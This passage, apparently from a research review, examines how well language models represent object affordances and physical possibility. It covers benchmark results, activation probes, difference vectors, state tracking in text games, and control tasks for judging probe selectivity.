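The comparison favours BERT because its input sentence contains the feature. BERT processes "balloon" and "deflates" together when it produces the vector for "A balloon deflates", so the vector may reflect whether the sentence is likely. GloVe's vector for "balloon" is the same whichever feature the researchers test.

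The perfect F1 scores for "has a back" and "does come in pairs" also warrant caution because the CSLB labels omit many true features. A classifier that had learned which objects have backs should disagree with the labels wherever people forgot to mention a back. Da and Kasai used different labels, a different classifier and a different BERT vector from Forbes and colleagues, so it is unclear why one study found a large advantage for fixed BERT and the other found none.

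Apidianaki and Garí Soler (2021), in *ALL Dolphins Are Intelligent and SOME Are Friendly*, gave BERT the harder task of separating a noun's typical properties from incidental ones. Their labels come from three English speakers who judged whether a property applies to all, most, some, few or none of the things a noun names. By these labels, being transparent is typical of jars but being breakable is not, because some jars don't break easily.

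They first had BERT fill in blanks, as in "most balloons are ___", for 509 nouns. With the best of eleven wordings, the larger version of BERT put at least one adjective from the McRae norms among its top ten predictions for 56% of the nouns. The wording closest to a question about affordances, "a balloon can be ___", did worse than listing the words that most often come before the noun in a large corpus. Some of the predictions counted as misses were reasonable. For mittens, the norms list "knitted" and "colourful", while BERT's predictions included "thick" and "removed".

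They then trained a logistic classifier on fixed BERT vectors for 1,566 adjective-noun pairs. In half of the pairs, the adjective described a typical property of the noun. For most pairs, they took one sentence containing the adjective and made a copy with the adjective removed. No adjective appeared in both the training and test sets. Otherwise, the classifier could have learned that "small", which the norms list for 120 of the 509 nouns, is usually typical.

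Classifiers using BERT's vectors reached 65.8% accuracy, compared with 59.3% and 55.9% for two kinds of static vector. Retraining the whole BERT model raised accuracy to 69.7%. The best static classifiers used only the adjective and not the noun, while the best BERT classifier used the noun's vectors with and without the adjective present. This is evidence that BERT's activations carry some information about whether a property suits a particular noun, though 66% accuracy on a balanced set is modest.

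### More data or new designs

Forbes and colleagues counted how often each verb and property appears in a corpus of about a trillion words and found no correlation between frequency and the model's success in connecting actions with properties. They concluded from this that neural models were "fundamentally limited" in physical reasoning and that "only new designs—not more data" could overcome the limit.

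The frequencies don't support that conclusion, because the researchers compared common and rare words within one trained model and did not vary how much text it learned from. A word's frequency is also a poor measure of how often writers connect it with a particular action. "Heavy" is a common word, but writers rarely explain that people push a wardrobe because it is too heavy to lift.

Da and Kasai varied the training text, but they tested a different ability, answering questions about everyday situations. BERT answered 82.3% of the questions correctly, and 84.5% after extra training on 44,000 reading-comprehension items that mentioned features it handled badly. Extra training on the same number of randomly selected items gave 84.0%, so choosing items by feature made little difference. The extra text improved accuracy without a change to the model's design, but people answered 97.4% correctly.

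Later models provide a stronger test because they keep BERT's basic transformer design but are much larger and learn from far more text. Gjerde, Cheung and Lagnado (2025) wrote 20 questions for *Reasoning about Affordances* in which the usual tool is missing and the answer is an unlikely substitute. For example, someone has to drive in a nail without a hammer, and the options include a saucepan, a screwdriver and a saw. The saucepan is the right answer because it has a flat, heavy base, although word association favours the screwdriver and the saw.

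The table gives the percentage of correct answers in their second experiment. Guessing would score 25% with four options and 11% with nine. A dash means the researchers did not run that test.

| Participant | Four options | Four options, after assessing each one in writing | Nine options |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 88.2 | – | 79.1 |
| GPT-4o | 81.3 | 86.0 | 71.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75.3 | 81.0 | 65.3 |
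| Claude 3 Sonnet | 51.0 | 55.0 | 32.3 |
| GPT-3.5 | 46.7 | 52.3 | 35.3 |

When GPT-4o assessed each object in writing before choosing, its score did not differ significantly from people's. Asked how to carry water without a glass, GPT-3.5 sometimes noted that a swimming cap is waterproof, but it usually rejected the cap because people wear it on their heads to keep water out. It was right 10% of the time. GPT-4o proposed turning the cap upside down to make a pouch and was right every time. Both models failed to identify a ruler as a tool for cutting a cucumber into cubes, though 80% of people did. They rejected the ruler as not sharp enough and usually chose a peeler. Gjerde and colleagues suggest that, without handling such things, it may be hard to learn how little sharpness is needed to cut a cucumber.

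These results are evidence against the claim that transformers needed a new design before they could reason from properties to actions. They do not show that more text caused the improvement, because the later models also differ from BERT in size and in how developers trained them to answer questions, and GPT-4o can process images. Twenty questions cover only a small sample of what people do with objects.

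The gains look smaller when a model has to explain exactly why an object will work. *CreativityBench* (Qian, Ha and colleagues, 2026) breaks about 4,000 objects into parts, the attributes of each part and the actions those attributes allow. A key can open a sealed box, for instance, because its tip is rigid and sharp. Ten models attempted 14,000 tasks that required unusual solutions of this kind. They could often pick a plausible object, but their performance fell by more than 60% when they also had to identify the right part and attribute.

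Larger models did better only up to a point, and the open model Qwen3-32B was better than models in the GPT-5 family at discovering new uses for tools. This supports a weaker version of the 2019 claim, that scale alone may not be enough. However, Qian and colleagues used a language model to help write the database, and some answers counted as errors may be sensible solutions that the database doesn't list.

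### Finding the action without knowing the object

When a question names the object, a model can answer from memory. *AFFORDANCE 20Q* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) removes the name by turning the problem into a game of twenty questions. The model being tested sees eight candidate actions, one of which suits a hidden object. It can ask up to 20 yes-or-no questions about the object's material, shape, size and surface before it must choose an action. A second model, Qwen3-14B, answers the questions from a description of the object and rejects any about the object's use or category.

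The benchmark has 1,009 games, with 454 objects and 59 actions. The researchers left out actions that depend on a hidden mechanism, such as heating food in a microwave, because no question about shape or material could reveal them. The player therefore has to infer actions from properties, which is the inference that interested Forbes and colleagues, but it can ask for more information when one property is not enough.

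Jiang and colleagues used the game to test the questions and answers a model generates. They did not examine its activations, so a wrong guess does not mean that the activations lack the relevant information. The same limit applies to other prompt-based tests, such as the test of uncommon affordances in *TEXT2AFFORD* (Adak, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024).

The table gives the percentage of games each of the 15 models won. The last column gives the results when the player also received a set of written rules.

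| Player | Without rules | With rules |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 45.9 | 40.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 41.4 | 33.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 41.3 | 37.9 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 40.5 | 38.5 |
| GPT-5 | 35.5 | 32.4 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 34.9 | 35.5 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 27.4 | 33.7 |
| Qwen3-14B | 27.3 | 32.9 |
| Phi-4-14B | 26.4 | 30.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 26.3 | 33.4 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 25.1 | 33.2 |
| GPT-5 mini | 22.8 | 31.2 |
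| Llama-3.1-8B | 18.4 | 31.3 |
| Ministral-8B | 17.7 | 28.0 |
| Nemotron-9B | 14.9 | 30.0 |

Random guessing wins 12.5% of games. Five volunteers won 64.2% of the games they played, about 18 points more than the best model. The human figure is uncertain because it comes from only five people, who played 30% of the games.

To test how much hiding the object's name mattered, Jiang and colleagues told the models what the object was in a subset of 295 games and asked them to pick the action straight away. Every model scored between 54.6% and 75.6%, far above its result on the same games with the name hidden. The researchers also asked four models to name the hidden object in games those models had won. None could do so in more than 9.2% of cases, so the models had usually won without first working out what the object was.

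The models did best on actions that can be predicted from a single property. They won 55% of the games about conducting heat, where it helps to know that the object is metal, and 51% of those about letting light through. They won only 4% of the games about sinking in water, where a player has to combine the object's material with whether it is hollow and whether it soaks up water.

Some of the losses come from poor questions. To measure how useful a question was, Jiang and colleagues chose representative objects for each action and counted how many were still consistent with the answers so far. From these counts, they computed b_t(a), the share belonging to action a after question t. The information gain of the question is

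IG_t = Σ b_t(a) log₂ [ b_t(a) / b_{t−1}(a) ]

where the sum runs over the eight actions. If eight equally likely actions become four equally likely ones, the gain is one bit. For the models, the gain collapsed after the fifth question and approached zero, although they usually went on asking. Other losses come from the inference itself. In a game where the object was a knife and the answer was "pierce through", MiniMax-M2.5 had learned enough by its fifth question but still guessed wrong.

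The conditions were also restrictive. Each model could produce at most 512 tokens per turn, which left little room to work through the options in writing, a step that had helped GPT-4o choose substitute tools. A player who asked three forbidden questions in a row lost the game. GPT-5 mini lost 36% of its games this way, and excluding them raises its score from 22.8% to 35.8%. GPT-5 and the Gemini 2.5 models date from 2025, so the results may understate what the strongest models could do by late 2026.

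The written rules supplied the link between properties and actions directly. A language model wrote them from facts in databases of common-sense knowledge. One rule said that an object can pierce things if it has a thin, pointed part made of a rigid material. The rules raised the scores of all eight of the smallest open models by 4 to 15 points, but lowered the scores of most of the stronger models.

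The main problem was that the correct action had a rule in only 67% of games. In those games, the rules raised success by an average of 18 points. In the others, they lowered it by 25 points, because the models tended to choose an action that had a rule even when it was wrong.

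## Decoding possible actions from sentences and scenes

Properties such as rigidity help predict what people can generally do with knives. Whether someone can carry out a particular action also depends on the other things involved and on what has already happened. A person can chill a drink with snow but not with fire, and can open a chest only while it is closed and unlocked. Researchers use single sentences to test whether language models distinguish snow from fire in such cases, and longer passages in which things change to test whether models keep track of the chest's state.

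### Possible, unlikely and impossible events

In *Shades of Zero*, Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025) wrote 70 items that each begin with an everyday action and have four endings. For "chilling a drink using", the probable ending is "ice", the improbable one is "snow", the impossible one is "fire", and the inconceivable one is "yesterday", an abstract noun where the action needs a physical thing.

All 70 items vary how or where someone does something, usually by changing the tool, material or place, which brings them closer to affordances than most test sentences. The most useful contrast is between chilling a drink with "snow" and chilling it with "fire". Using snow is unusual but possible, so Gibson would count it among the things snow affords, whereas a list of customary uses would probably leave it out. A method that separates these two endings therefore has to detect more than whether a use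 is customary. The contrast between "fire" and "yesterday" is mostly about whether the sentence makes sense. A few impossible endings are also strange as objects, such as the rainbow in an item about washing hair, which nobody could pick up.

Hu and colleagues asked 149 people to sort the events into the four categories. People agreed with the intended label for 96% of the probable events, 55% of the improbable ones, 63% of the impossible ones and 83% of the inconceivable ones. Most disagreements were between neighbouring categories, such as probable and improbable. People agreed much more on whether an event was possible at all, calling the improbable events probable or improbable 91% of the time and the impossible events impossible or nonsense 87% of the time.

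To test language models, the researchers measured the surprisal of each ending:

S(c | p) = −log P(c | p)

Here p is the beginning of the item, c is the ending, and P is the probability the model gives the ending. They averaged the surprisal over the tokens in the ending so that long endings would not seem less likely because of their length. The table shows how much the average surprisal rose from each category to the next, after an adjustment for how common the endings are in a large corpus.

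| Model | Probable to improbable | Improbable to impossible | Impossible to inconceivable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word-sequence counts | 0.38 | 0.10 | 0.39 |
| GPT-2 | 0.88 | 0.87 | 1.51 |
| GPT-2 XL | 0.87 | 1.23 | 1.51 |
| Llama-3 8B | 1.19 | 1.31 | 1.16 |
| Llama-3 70B | 1.16 | 1.40 | 1.30 |

The model in the top row only counts how often word sequences occur in 2.6 trillion tokens of text. None of its three increases was statistically significant, but all of the neural models' increases were. The exact phrases are too rare to count, so the neural models must generalise from other sentences. They could still be relying on word association, because the vector for "snow" may be closer to the vector for "chill" than the vector for "fire" is. Hu and colleagues did not run that comparison with static vectors.

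Some other tests rule out simple word association by comparing sentences that contain the same words in a different order. In *Event knowledge in large language models*, Kauf, Ivanova and colleagues (2022) swapped the two nouns in sentences such as "The teacher bought the laptop". Both versions have the same average of static word vectors, so that average can't be used to tell them apart. The five language models tested, from BERT to the 30-billion-parameter MPT, gave the sensible version a higher probability in 93% to 98% of the pairs with a person and a thing. When both nouns named people or animals, as in "The nanny tutored the boy", the models were right in 74% to 84% of pairs, compared with 95% for people.

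A model's probability for a single sentence is a poor guide to whether the event is possible, because it also depends on how common the words are. In each model, the probabilities of the sensible and swapped versions of a sentence were strongly correlated (0.57 to 0.95), whereas people's plausibility ratings of the two versions had a weak negative correlation. Fiction is another problem. Hu and colleagues point out that "dragon" is a likely word after "The wizard plucked a scale from his fire-breathing", although dragons do not exist.

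### Modal difference vectors

Lepori, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Is This Just Fantasy?*, looked for a clearer signal in the activations. They ran the 70 items through a model as full sentences, such as "Someone baked a cake inside a freezer", and took the activation at the final full stop, where the model has processed every word. For two categories, such as probable and impossible, they subtracted one activation from the other within each item and averaged the differences:

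d = (1/m) Σ (r_i⁺ − r_i⁻)

Here r_i⁺ is the activation for the probable version of item i, r_i⁻ is the activation for the impossible version, and m is the number of items. The researchers call d a modal difference vector. Four categories make six pairs, so each model has six vectors. For each vector, they chose the layer that worked best on held-out items.

To classify a new pair of sentences, the method computes r · d for each and labels the one with the higher value as more probable. For an invented example with two-entry activations, suppose the differences in two items are (2, −1) and (2, 1), so d = (2, 0). If two new sentences have activations (5, 2) and (3, 6), their values are 10 and 6, and the method labels the first as more probable. Because the method only compares the two sentences, it does not determine whether either event is possible.

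The arithmetic is the same as for the affordance vector, and the average of the differences again equals the difference of the averages. But the activations are better inputs than word vectors. Both groups of sentences have the same beginnings, so whatever the activations encode about baking or cakes alone tends to cancel. Each activation also depends on the combination of words, whereas the affordance vector combines vectors for words that the program has never put together in a sentence.

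Lepori and colleagues tested eleven models: four sizes of GPT-2, two of Llama 3.2, three of OLMo 2 and two of Gemma 2. They compared the vectors with sentence probability, with random directions and with the directions along which activations vary most in ordinary text. They derived all the vectors from the 70 items but took the test sentences from three other datasets with different kinds of violation. One includes biological impossibilities, such as a person being born with wings. The others include sentences in which an object does something only a person can do, such as a laptop buying a teacher.

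In the five models with at least two billion parameters, the vectors matched or beat sentence probability on every pair of categories in these datasets, and they also beat the other directions. Results for the six smaller models were mixed, and sentence probability was better at separating probable sentences from inconceivable ones.

The hardest test used misleading associations. "The scientific research was funded by the traveler" describes something unlikely but possible, while the same sentence ending in "microscope" describes something impossible. Microscopes are closely associated with research, however, and sentence probability systematically favoured the impossible version. The difference vectors reliably separated such pairs, which is good evidence that they capture more than word association.

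### The boundary that forms last

The categories separate in the same order across layers, model sizes and stages of training. Inconceivable sentences separate from the rest in the earliest layers, in the smallest models and after the least training. Probable and impossible events separate next, followed by probable and improbable ones. Improbable and impossible events separate last. Hu and colleagues tested one OLMo model at ten stages of training and found that this last distinction also emerged late in its sentence probabilities.

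Knowledge of affordances requires this late distinction. An agent that needs to cool a drink without ice has to know that snow will work and fire will not, though both are unusual choices. It can't work this out from knowing that cooling a drink with "yesterday" is nonsense or that ice is the normal choice.

The improbable–impossible vector is also the hardest to interpret. Lepori and colleagues compared the positions of sentences along each vector with people's ratings of them. Positions on the probable–improbable vector mainly followed how likely people thought the event was. Positions on the impossible–inconceivable vector followed how easily people could picture it. But positions on the improbable–impossible vector correlated with likelihood, ease of picturing, grammar and whether the sentence made sense. The vector may therefore combine physical possibility with other things that make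 a sentence sound wrong.

People disagree about whether some events are possible, so the researchers also tried to predict what share of people would call each event possible. For each sentence, they trained a logistic regression on people's answers about all the other sentences, using the sentences' positions on three difference vectors as inputs. They compared this with a regression that used sentence probability. The table shows some of their examples for Gemma 2 9B, with the share of people who called each event possible and the share each regression predicted.

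| Event | People | Predicted from difference vectors | Predicted from sentence probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleaning a car | 100% | 99% | 70% |
| Cleaning a road | 97% | 94% | 62% |
| Cleaning a cloud | 5% | 9% | 57% |
| Staying awake for five hours | 100% | 94% | 59% |
| Staying awake for five days | 53% | 67% | 63% |
| Staying awake for five years | 5% | 25% | 60% |

The difference vectors predicted three sets of human judgments better than probability or the other directions did. They also better predicted which sentences people would disagree about. The examples are encouraging for affordances because cars, roads and clouds differ in whether a person can clean them. However, the regression learned its boundary from human answers, so the result shows that the information is available, not that the model itself uses that boundary.

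Lepori and colleagues ran a preliminary test of whether the vectors affect a model's output by adding them to the activations of two small models as they completed sentences. After "Someone measured the furniture using a", Gemma 2 2B normally produced "tape measure" and "ruler". When steered towards impossible completions, it produced "telescope" and "microscope", but also "laser", which would work. Some completions were only fragments. The unmodified model gave the altered completions lower probabilities, but it would also do this for broken text.

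### Plausibility probes, layer by layer

Kauf and colleagues had already trained probes to separate plausible from implausible sentences. They fitted one logistic regression per layer and another to the static vectors at the model's input. Each probe received a single activation as a summary of the sentence, taken from a special marker at its beginning or end. The plausible and implausible versions of a sentence were always both in the training set or both in the test set. To set an upper limit for the probes, they ran the same classifier on people's plausibility ratings.

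For sentences with a person and a thing, the probes reached this limit in the late layers and, in some models, the middle ones. For sentences with two people or animals, they rose above chance later and generally stayed below the limit. Probes trained on the first kind of sentence did worse on the second, whereas probes trained on the second did about equally well on both.

When Kauf and colleagues trained the probes on active sentences and tested them on passive ones, or the reverse, accuracy fell below chance in the early layers and was sometimes at chance in the late ones. A probe that scores below chance has probably learned a cue that reverses between the two forms, such as word order. In an active sentence about a person and a thing, for example, the event is plausible if the person comes first, but "The laptop was bought by the teacher" is plausible with the laptop first. Probes trained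 on both forms did as well as those trained and tested on only one. The activations therefore contain plausibility information that holds for both forms, but a probe may miss it if its training examples don't rule out cues that work for only one.

Few of these sentences concern what an object allows someone to do. Kauf and colleagues used 690 pairs in which one version is less plausible. In 295 of them, they swapped the two participants, which tests who can act on whom. A model could recognize that a laptop can't buy a teacher without knowing what a teacher can do with a laptop. In the other 395, they changed the object, as in "The actor won the award" and "The actor won the battle", but both versions describe possible events. None of the 690 pairs was therefore designed to test whether an object permits an action. The 70 items by Hu and colleagues and some sentences in the dataset with the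 car and the cloud do test this. The difference vectors come from sentences suited to testing what objects permit, but much of the evidence that they transfer comes from sentences about which nouns can be agents.

Studies also label the same sentence differently. Kauf and colleagues class a sentence about a laptop buying a teacher as impossible, while Lepori and colleagues count it as inconceivable. So a probe for "impossible" may detect events that break the laws of physics in one study and misused verbs in another.

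### Keeping track of beakers and chests

An action can become possible or impossible as events unfold in a text. For example, a character can't open a chest while it is locked, even though the word "chest" stays the same. *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models* (Li, Nye and Andreas, 2021) tested whether activations reflect such changes.

The researchers used BART and T5, language models in which an encoder turns the text so far into activations and a decoder uses these to write the continuation. They first trained both models further on Alchemy passages and transcripts of TextWorld games. An Alchemy passage states what seven beakers contain, then gives instructions to drain, pour or mix them. The models learned to predict the next instruction in Alchemy, and the next command and the game's reply in TextWorld. The models were never given a list of the facts that were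 true.

The researchers then froze the encoder and trained a probe to judge statements about the current scene. For the statement "the chest is open", the probe takes two lists of numbers. One, e, is the average activation when the encoder processes the statement alone. The other, h, is the average activation over all mentions of the chest in the game transcript. For each possible answer k (true, false or unknown), the TextWorld probe computes

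score_k = eᵀ W_k h + b_k

and gives the answer with the highest score. W_k is a table of weights and b_k a constant. "Unknown" is necessary because a player who hasn't visited the kitchen can't know what is in it. The Alchemy probe is similar, but it picks the single best description of each beaker's contents.

The table gives the percentage of correct answers. A beaker or object counts as correct only if every statement about it is right, and a scene counts as correct only if every beaker or object in it does. The TextWorld objects include pairs of objects, such as a key and the chest it is in.

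| Source of the answers | Beakers | Alchemy scenes | TextWorld objects | TextWorld scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on T5 | 75.5 | 14.3 | 96.9 | 53.8 |
| Probe on BART | 75.0 | 7.6 | 95.2 | 48.7 |
| Probe on T5 without the extra training | 74.1 | 4.3 | 94.3 | 38.9 |
| Probe on BART without the extra training | 69.3 | 1.1 | 91.1 | 23.2 |
| Probe on a model that saw only the extra training | 62.8 | 1.5 | 81.2 | 14.4 |
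| Probe on a model with random weights | 64.9 | 0.4 | 74.5 | 11.3 |
| Assuming nothing has changed | 62.7 | 0.0 | 74.1 | 9.7 |
| Most frequent final state | 32.4 | 0.0 | 81.8 | 1.8 |

The random-weight model is the most informative control. Its activations contain the words of the passage in scrambled form, so a probe strong enough to compute the state from the words alone could do so here too. Probing this model gets 11.3% of TextWorld scenes right, compared with 53.8% for T5. Most of the difference comes from pretraining on ordinary text, since T5 reaches 38.9% without training on any TextWorld games.

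The beaker scores are less impressive than they look because many beakers never change, and assuming that nothing happened is correct for 62.7% of them. In an analysis of BART, the probe was wrong about 13.3% of the beakers that ended up unchanged and 44.6% of those whose contents changed. Its error rate rose from 11.3% after one action to 33.4% after four. When Li and colleagues trained a whole BART decoder to write out the final state, it got 53.5% of scenes right, compared with 7.6% for the linear probe. The same decoder got none right with a randomly initialised encoder, so the activations probably hold information that a linear probe misses.

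The results are better for the facts that determine whether a player can open something. The BART probe was wrong about 0.35% of statements that something was closed, 0.47% that something was locked and 0.04% that something was open, compared with 6.2% of statements that one thing was on another and 11.8% of statements about the direction of one room from another. Error rates can be low because a fact is nearly always false, but these models got all the single-object properties in a scene right 94.5% of the time, compared with 33.4% for always choosing the most frequent state.

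### Where the state is, and what happens when it changes

Li and colleagues trained probes on individual tokens to find where the encoder holds this information. In Alchemy, the current contents of a beaker were easiest to decode from the words that stated its original contents, especially the colour. For example, the activation at "green" in "the second beaker has 2 green" can reflect whether a later instruction has emptied the beaker, because the encoder processes the passage in both directions. Probes on tokens about other beakers did hardly better than guessing the most frequent state.

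In TextWorld, information about an object's state is less local. The last mention of an object gave the best results, presumably because it comes closest to the latest change. But a probe could decode the state of a chest almost as well from mentions of a different object, such as a key. On T5, this lowered the share of objects decoded correctly from 94.6% to 93.2%.

Li and colleagues then edited the activations to see whether the decoder would write something different. They created two Alchemy passages with the same starting contents, one ending with an instruction that empties the first beaker and the other with an instruction that empties the second. In the activations from the first passage, they replaced those for the second beaker's description with the corresponding activations from the second passage. No text had produced this combination, but it should represent a scene in which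 both beakers are empty. A sensible continuation would avoid draining, mixing or pouring from either beaker.

The table shows how often the next instruction was consistent with both beakers being empty.

| Activations given to the decoder | BART | T5 |
|---|---|---|
| From the passage that empties the first beaker | 20.4% | 37.9% |
| From the passage that empties the second beaker | 16.1% | 29.1% |
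| Combined | 57.7% | 75.4% |

The test comes close to testing affordances, because an empty beaker doesn't afford draining and the edited activations make the decoder less likely to suggest it. But the researchers copied over all of the activations for the beaker's description, not just the direction their probe had found. The result shows that something in those activations affects which action comes next, but not that the decoder uses the same information as the probe. The scoring rule is also coarser than the real affordances because, as Li and colleagues state it, no pouring action may involve an empty beaker, though people can pour something into one.

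### Did the model track the state, or did the probe?

A probe may learn to work out the state itself, using the language model only as a record of the actions. Jin and Rinard (2024), in *Latent Causal Probing*, designed a baseline to measure this. They trained a 350-million-parameter language model from scratch on programs for a robot in an eight-by-eight grid. Each of the million examples gave the starting grid, the final grid and a program of six to ten actions, such as "move" and "turn left", that led from one to the other. The examples did not include the states in between.

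Probes then had to predict where the robot was after each action, which way it faced and whether it faced a rock. If rocks block the robot, whether it faces one determines whether it can move forward. The researchers left the real end state out of the text used for probing because it could have revealed the answers.

The baseline keeps the activations but replaces the labels with where the robot would have gone in an invented world, in which "turn right" turns it left, "turn left" moves it forward and "move" turns it right. A probe should do better on the real labels than on these if it relies on the language model having tracked the state, but equally well on both if it works out the state from the actions itself.

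Let acc(A, B) be the probe's accuracy when the language model learns from world A and the probe's labels come from world B. With M for the real world and M′ for the invented one, the contribution of what the model learned is acc(M, M) − acc(M′, M). Computing it directly would require training a second language model in the invented world. Jin and Rinard avoid this by choosing a world M′ in which acc(M, M′) is at least as large as acc(M′, M). Then

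acc(M, M) − acc(M, M′) ≤ acc(M, M) − acc(M′, M)

so the difference on the left, which needs only a second probe, can't overstate the model's contribution.

The differences were positive for all the probes, but higher accuracy did not always mean a larger difference. With the largest probe, accuracy was about 51% for the states after six to ten actions, and about 15 points of that could be attributed to the model. For states after fewer or more actions, accuracy was about 58%, but only about 7 points could be attributed to the model. The model's training included no end states at those lengths.

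The difference also depends on the invented world. It was around zero when Jin and Rinard only swapped left and right. That swap usually mirrors the robot's path, so the real and invented labels are very similar, and a difference near zero doesn't show that the model failed to track the robot.

*Computation, Not Memory* (2026) compares probes with classifiers that receive only the visible transcript, using Qwen3-8B as an agent working on files that may be locked. The probes predict whether a file is locked from the activation at the last token of the prompt. They showed no clear advantage over the text classifiers. Their accuracy fell from 0.92–0.96 just after the text had stated the lock value to 0.55–0.70 five turns later, and the accuracy of a rule that repeats the last written value also fell. Replaying all the commands in order recovers every lock state exactly, so the text contained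 the necessary information.

This result doesn't contradict the TextWorld one, because the models, tasks and tokens differ. Li and colleagues averaged over every mention of an object, while a probe on the last token of a prompt can detect only the information represented at that token. The model may still compute the lock state later, when it is needed. But the comparison shows that a high score just after a change can come from copying recent text.

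### From a decoded state to an available action

Suppose that a probe decodes a scene perfectly. Someone who wants to know what the player can do still needs rules that connect states with actions. In this invented game, a chest is locked, its key lies on a table, and there is an apple inside. Two of the rules are

can open = closed and not locked

can unlock = locked and player holds a key that fits

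The table follows the game through three commands and lists the actions that the rules allow on the chest and its contents.

| Moment | Decoded state | Available actions |
|---|---|---|
| Start | chest closed and locked, key on table | none |
| After "take key" | chest closed and locked, player holds key | unlock chest |
| After "unlock chest" | chest closed and not locked, player holds key | open chest, lock chest |
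| After "open chest" | chest open, apple inside, player holds key | close chest, take apple, put key in chest |

The researcher supplied the rules behind every entry in the last column. A model could track the lock perfectly without encoding that locks prevent opening, and the table would look the same. The rules may also depend on the player. If the lid is too heavy for a toddler, the unlocked chest affords opening to a parent but not to the toddler, although the decoded state is the same for both.

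It might seem better to skip the state and train a probe on the label "can open". But a linear probe can apply the rule by itself. Let closed and locked each be 1 if true and 0 if false, and let the probe compute

closed − locked − 0.5

The result is 0.5 for a chest that is closed but not locked, and −0.5 for one that is locked or already open. A probe will therefore label every chest correctly even if the activations contain only whether the chest is closed and whether it is locked. Its success wouldn't show that the model had combined these two facts to represent whether the chest can be opened.

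Predicting whether a key fits a lock is a stricter test. Suppose a key fits only a lock of the same metal. Let k be 1 for a brass key and 0 for an iron one, and define l the same way for the lock. A linear probe computes w₁k + w₂l + b, which must be positive when the metals match and negative when they differ. The matching cases require b > 0 and w₁ + w₂ + b > 0, so w₁ + w₂ + 2b > 0. The mismatches require w₁ + b < 0 and w₂ + b < 0, so w₁ + w₂ + 2b < 0. These conditions contradict each other, so the probe must fail if the activations encode only the key's metal and the lock's metal, each along its own direction. If it succeeds on keys and locks outside its training data, the activations must already contain information about the combination.

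Several recent studies train probes on targets closer to actions. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), a small neural network predicted GPT-OSS-20B's next action from its activations with 66.5% accuracy, compared with 25% for guessing. But the network predicts the action that the model went on to choose, so a correct prediction that it will go left doesn't indicate whether it could also have gone right.

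*A Close Look At World Model Recovery In Supervised Fine-Tuned LLM Planners* (2026) trains one set of probes to predict whether an action is valid and another to predict each fact about the state that would follow. Similarly, *Probing a Vision-Language-Action Model for Symbolic States* (2025) uses separate probes for object states and action states in a robot model. An action's validity in a planning problem is close to an affordance in Gibson's sense, because it depends on the current situation.

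In the planning study, invalid actions often make up more than 90% of the labels, so even F1 is easy to misread. If exactly 90% of the actions are invalid, a rule that calls every action invalid has an F1 of 0.95 when "invalid" is the positive label and 0 when "valid" is.

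## Controls and baselines for affordance probes

An affordance probe may score well even if the language model has computed nothing about actions. The probe can memorise a label for each word in its training data, pick up on the words that usually surround an object in text, or recognise an object's category and give the whole category the same label. These problems are harder to notice than a rule that labels every action invalid, which fails on every valid action. Each needs a different control.

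### Random labels and memorisation

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, asked how much of a probe's score comes from its own capacity to memorise. They used part-of-speech tagging, in which the probe assigns each word in a sentence to one of 45 classes, such as singular noun or past-tense verb. For comparison, they built a control task with the same words and classes, but drew a class at random for each word in the vocabulary. Every occurrence of "run" might count as a preposition, whatever the sentence. A language model's training can't help with such labels, so the probe has to recognise each word and memorise its label. The difference between the two scores is the probe's selectivity:

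selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

The table gives their results, in per cent, for three probes on the same layer of ELMo.

| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

All three probes perform equally well on the real labels. But the large network could have learned almost any labelling of the vocabulary, so its 97.3% is weaker evidence about ELMo. Dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training, is a common remedy, but it did not reliably make the networks more selective.

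Selectivity can also change which layer looks better. The linear probe was more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to recover from the first layer, and that the probe uses it to predict the class. An affordance probe could likewise score well on "can be poured into" at one layer only because "cup" is easy to identify there.

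How well a probe memorises the control's random labels also depends on the representation it works with. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that a probe built from prompts reached 74.5% on random labels, although other tests suggested that the probe itself could learn very little.

### When the test objects are new

Words recur in part-of-speech tagging, so a random label memorised in training is useful again in testing. If s is the share of test items whose words appeared in training and c is the accuracy of guessing, the best possible score on random labels is

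s + (1 − s)c

When a probe is tested only on objects it never saw in training, the best accuracy it can expect on random labels is the share of the most common label. Suppose a probe for pouring is trained on 400 nouns and tested on 100 others, a fifth of which are containers, and gets 90% right. With random labels in the same proportions, the best strategy is to answer "no" every time, which gets about 80%. The probe's selectivity, its accuracy on the real labels minus its accuracy on the random ones, is therefore about 10 points, the same as its lead over the majority baseline.

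In *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026) used probes to predict how common a word sequence is. They scored the probes by R², the share of the variation in the true values that the predictions explain. R² is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for always predicting the average and negative for anything worse. The control probes had negative scores because the test sequences were new, so selectivity, the real probe's score minus the control's, was higher than the real probe's own score.

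*From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), which probes for how often a letter occurs in a word, leaves out control tasks on the grounds that a probe that only memorised its training words would fall to chance on new ones. That is correct, but a probe can still exploit the similarity between new words and training words. The vectors for "mug" and "cup" are close, so a probe trained on "cup" will probably label "mug" correctly without any information about pouring. Control tasks can't reveal this, because their labels are assigned at random, regardless of which words are similar.

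*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, goes too far when it takes high selectivity as a sign that a representation "genuinely encodes" the target property. An affordance probe would be highly selective even if it only distinguished containers from tools.

Control tasks remain useful when the same objects recur with different labels, as chests do in text games, but their results still need careful interpretation. Wang and colleagues found negative selectivity at every stage of training for two grammatical properties that depend on the sentence, meaning that a random label fixed to each word was easier to read from the activations than the real label, which varied with context. Whether a chest can be opened now also varies with context, so negative selectivity would not show that the activations lack the chest's state.

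### Counting bits instead of errors

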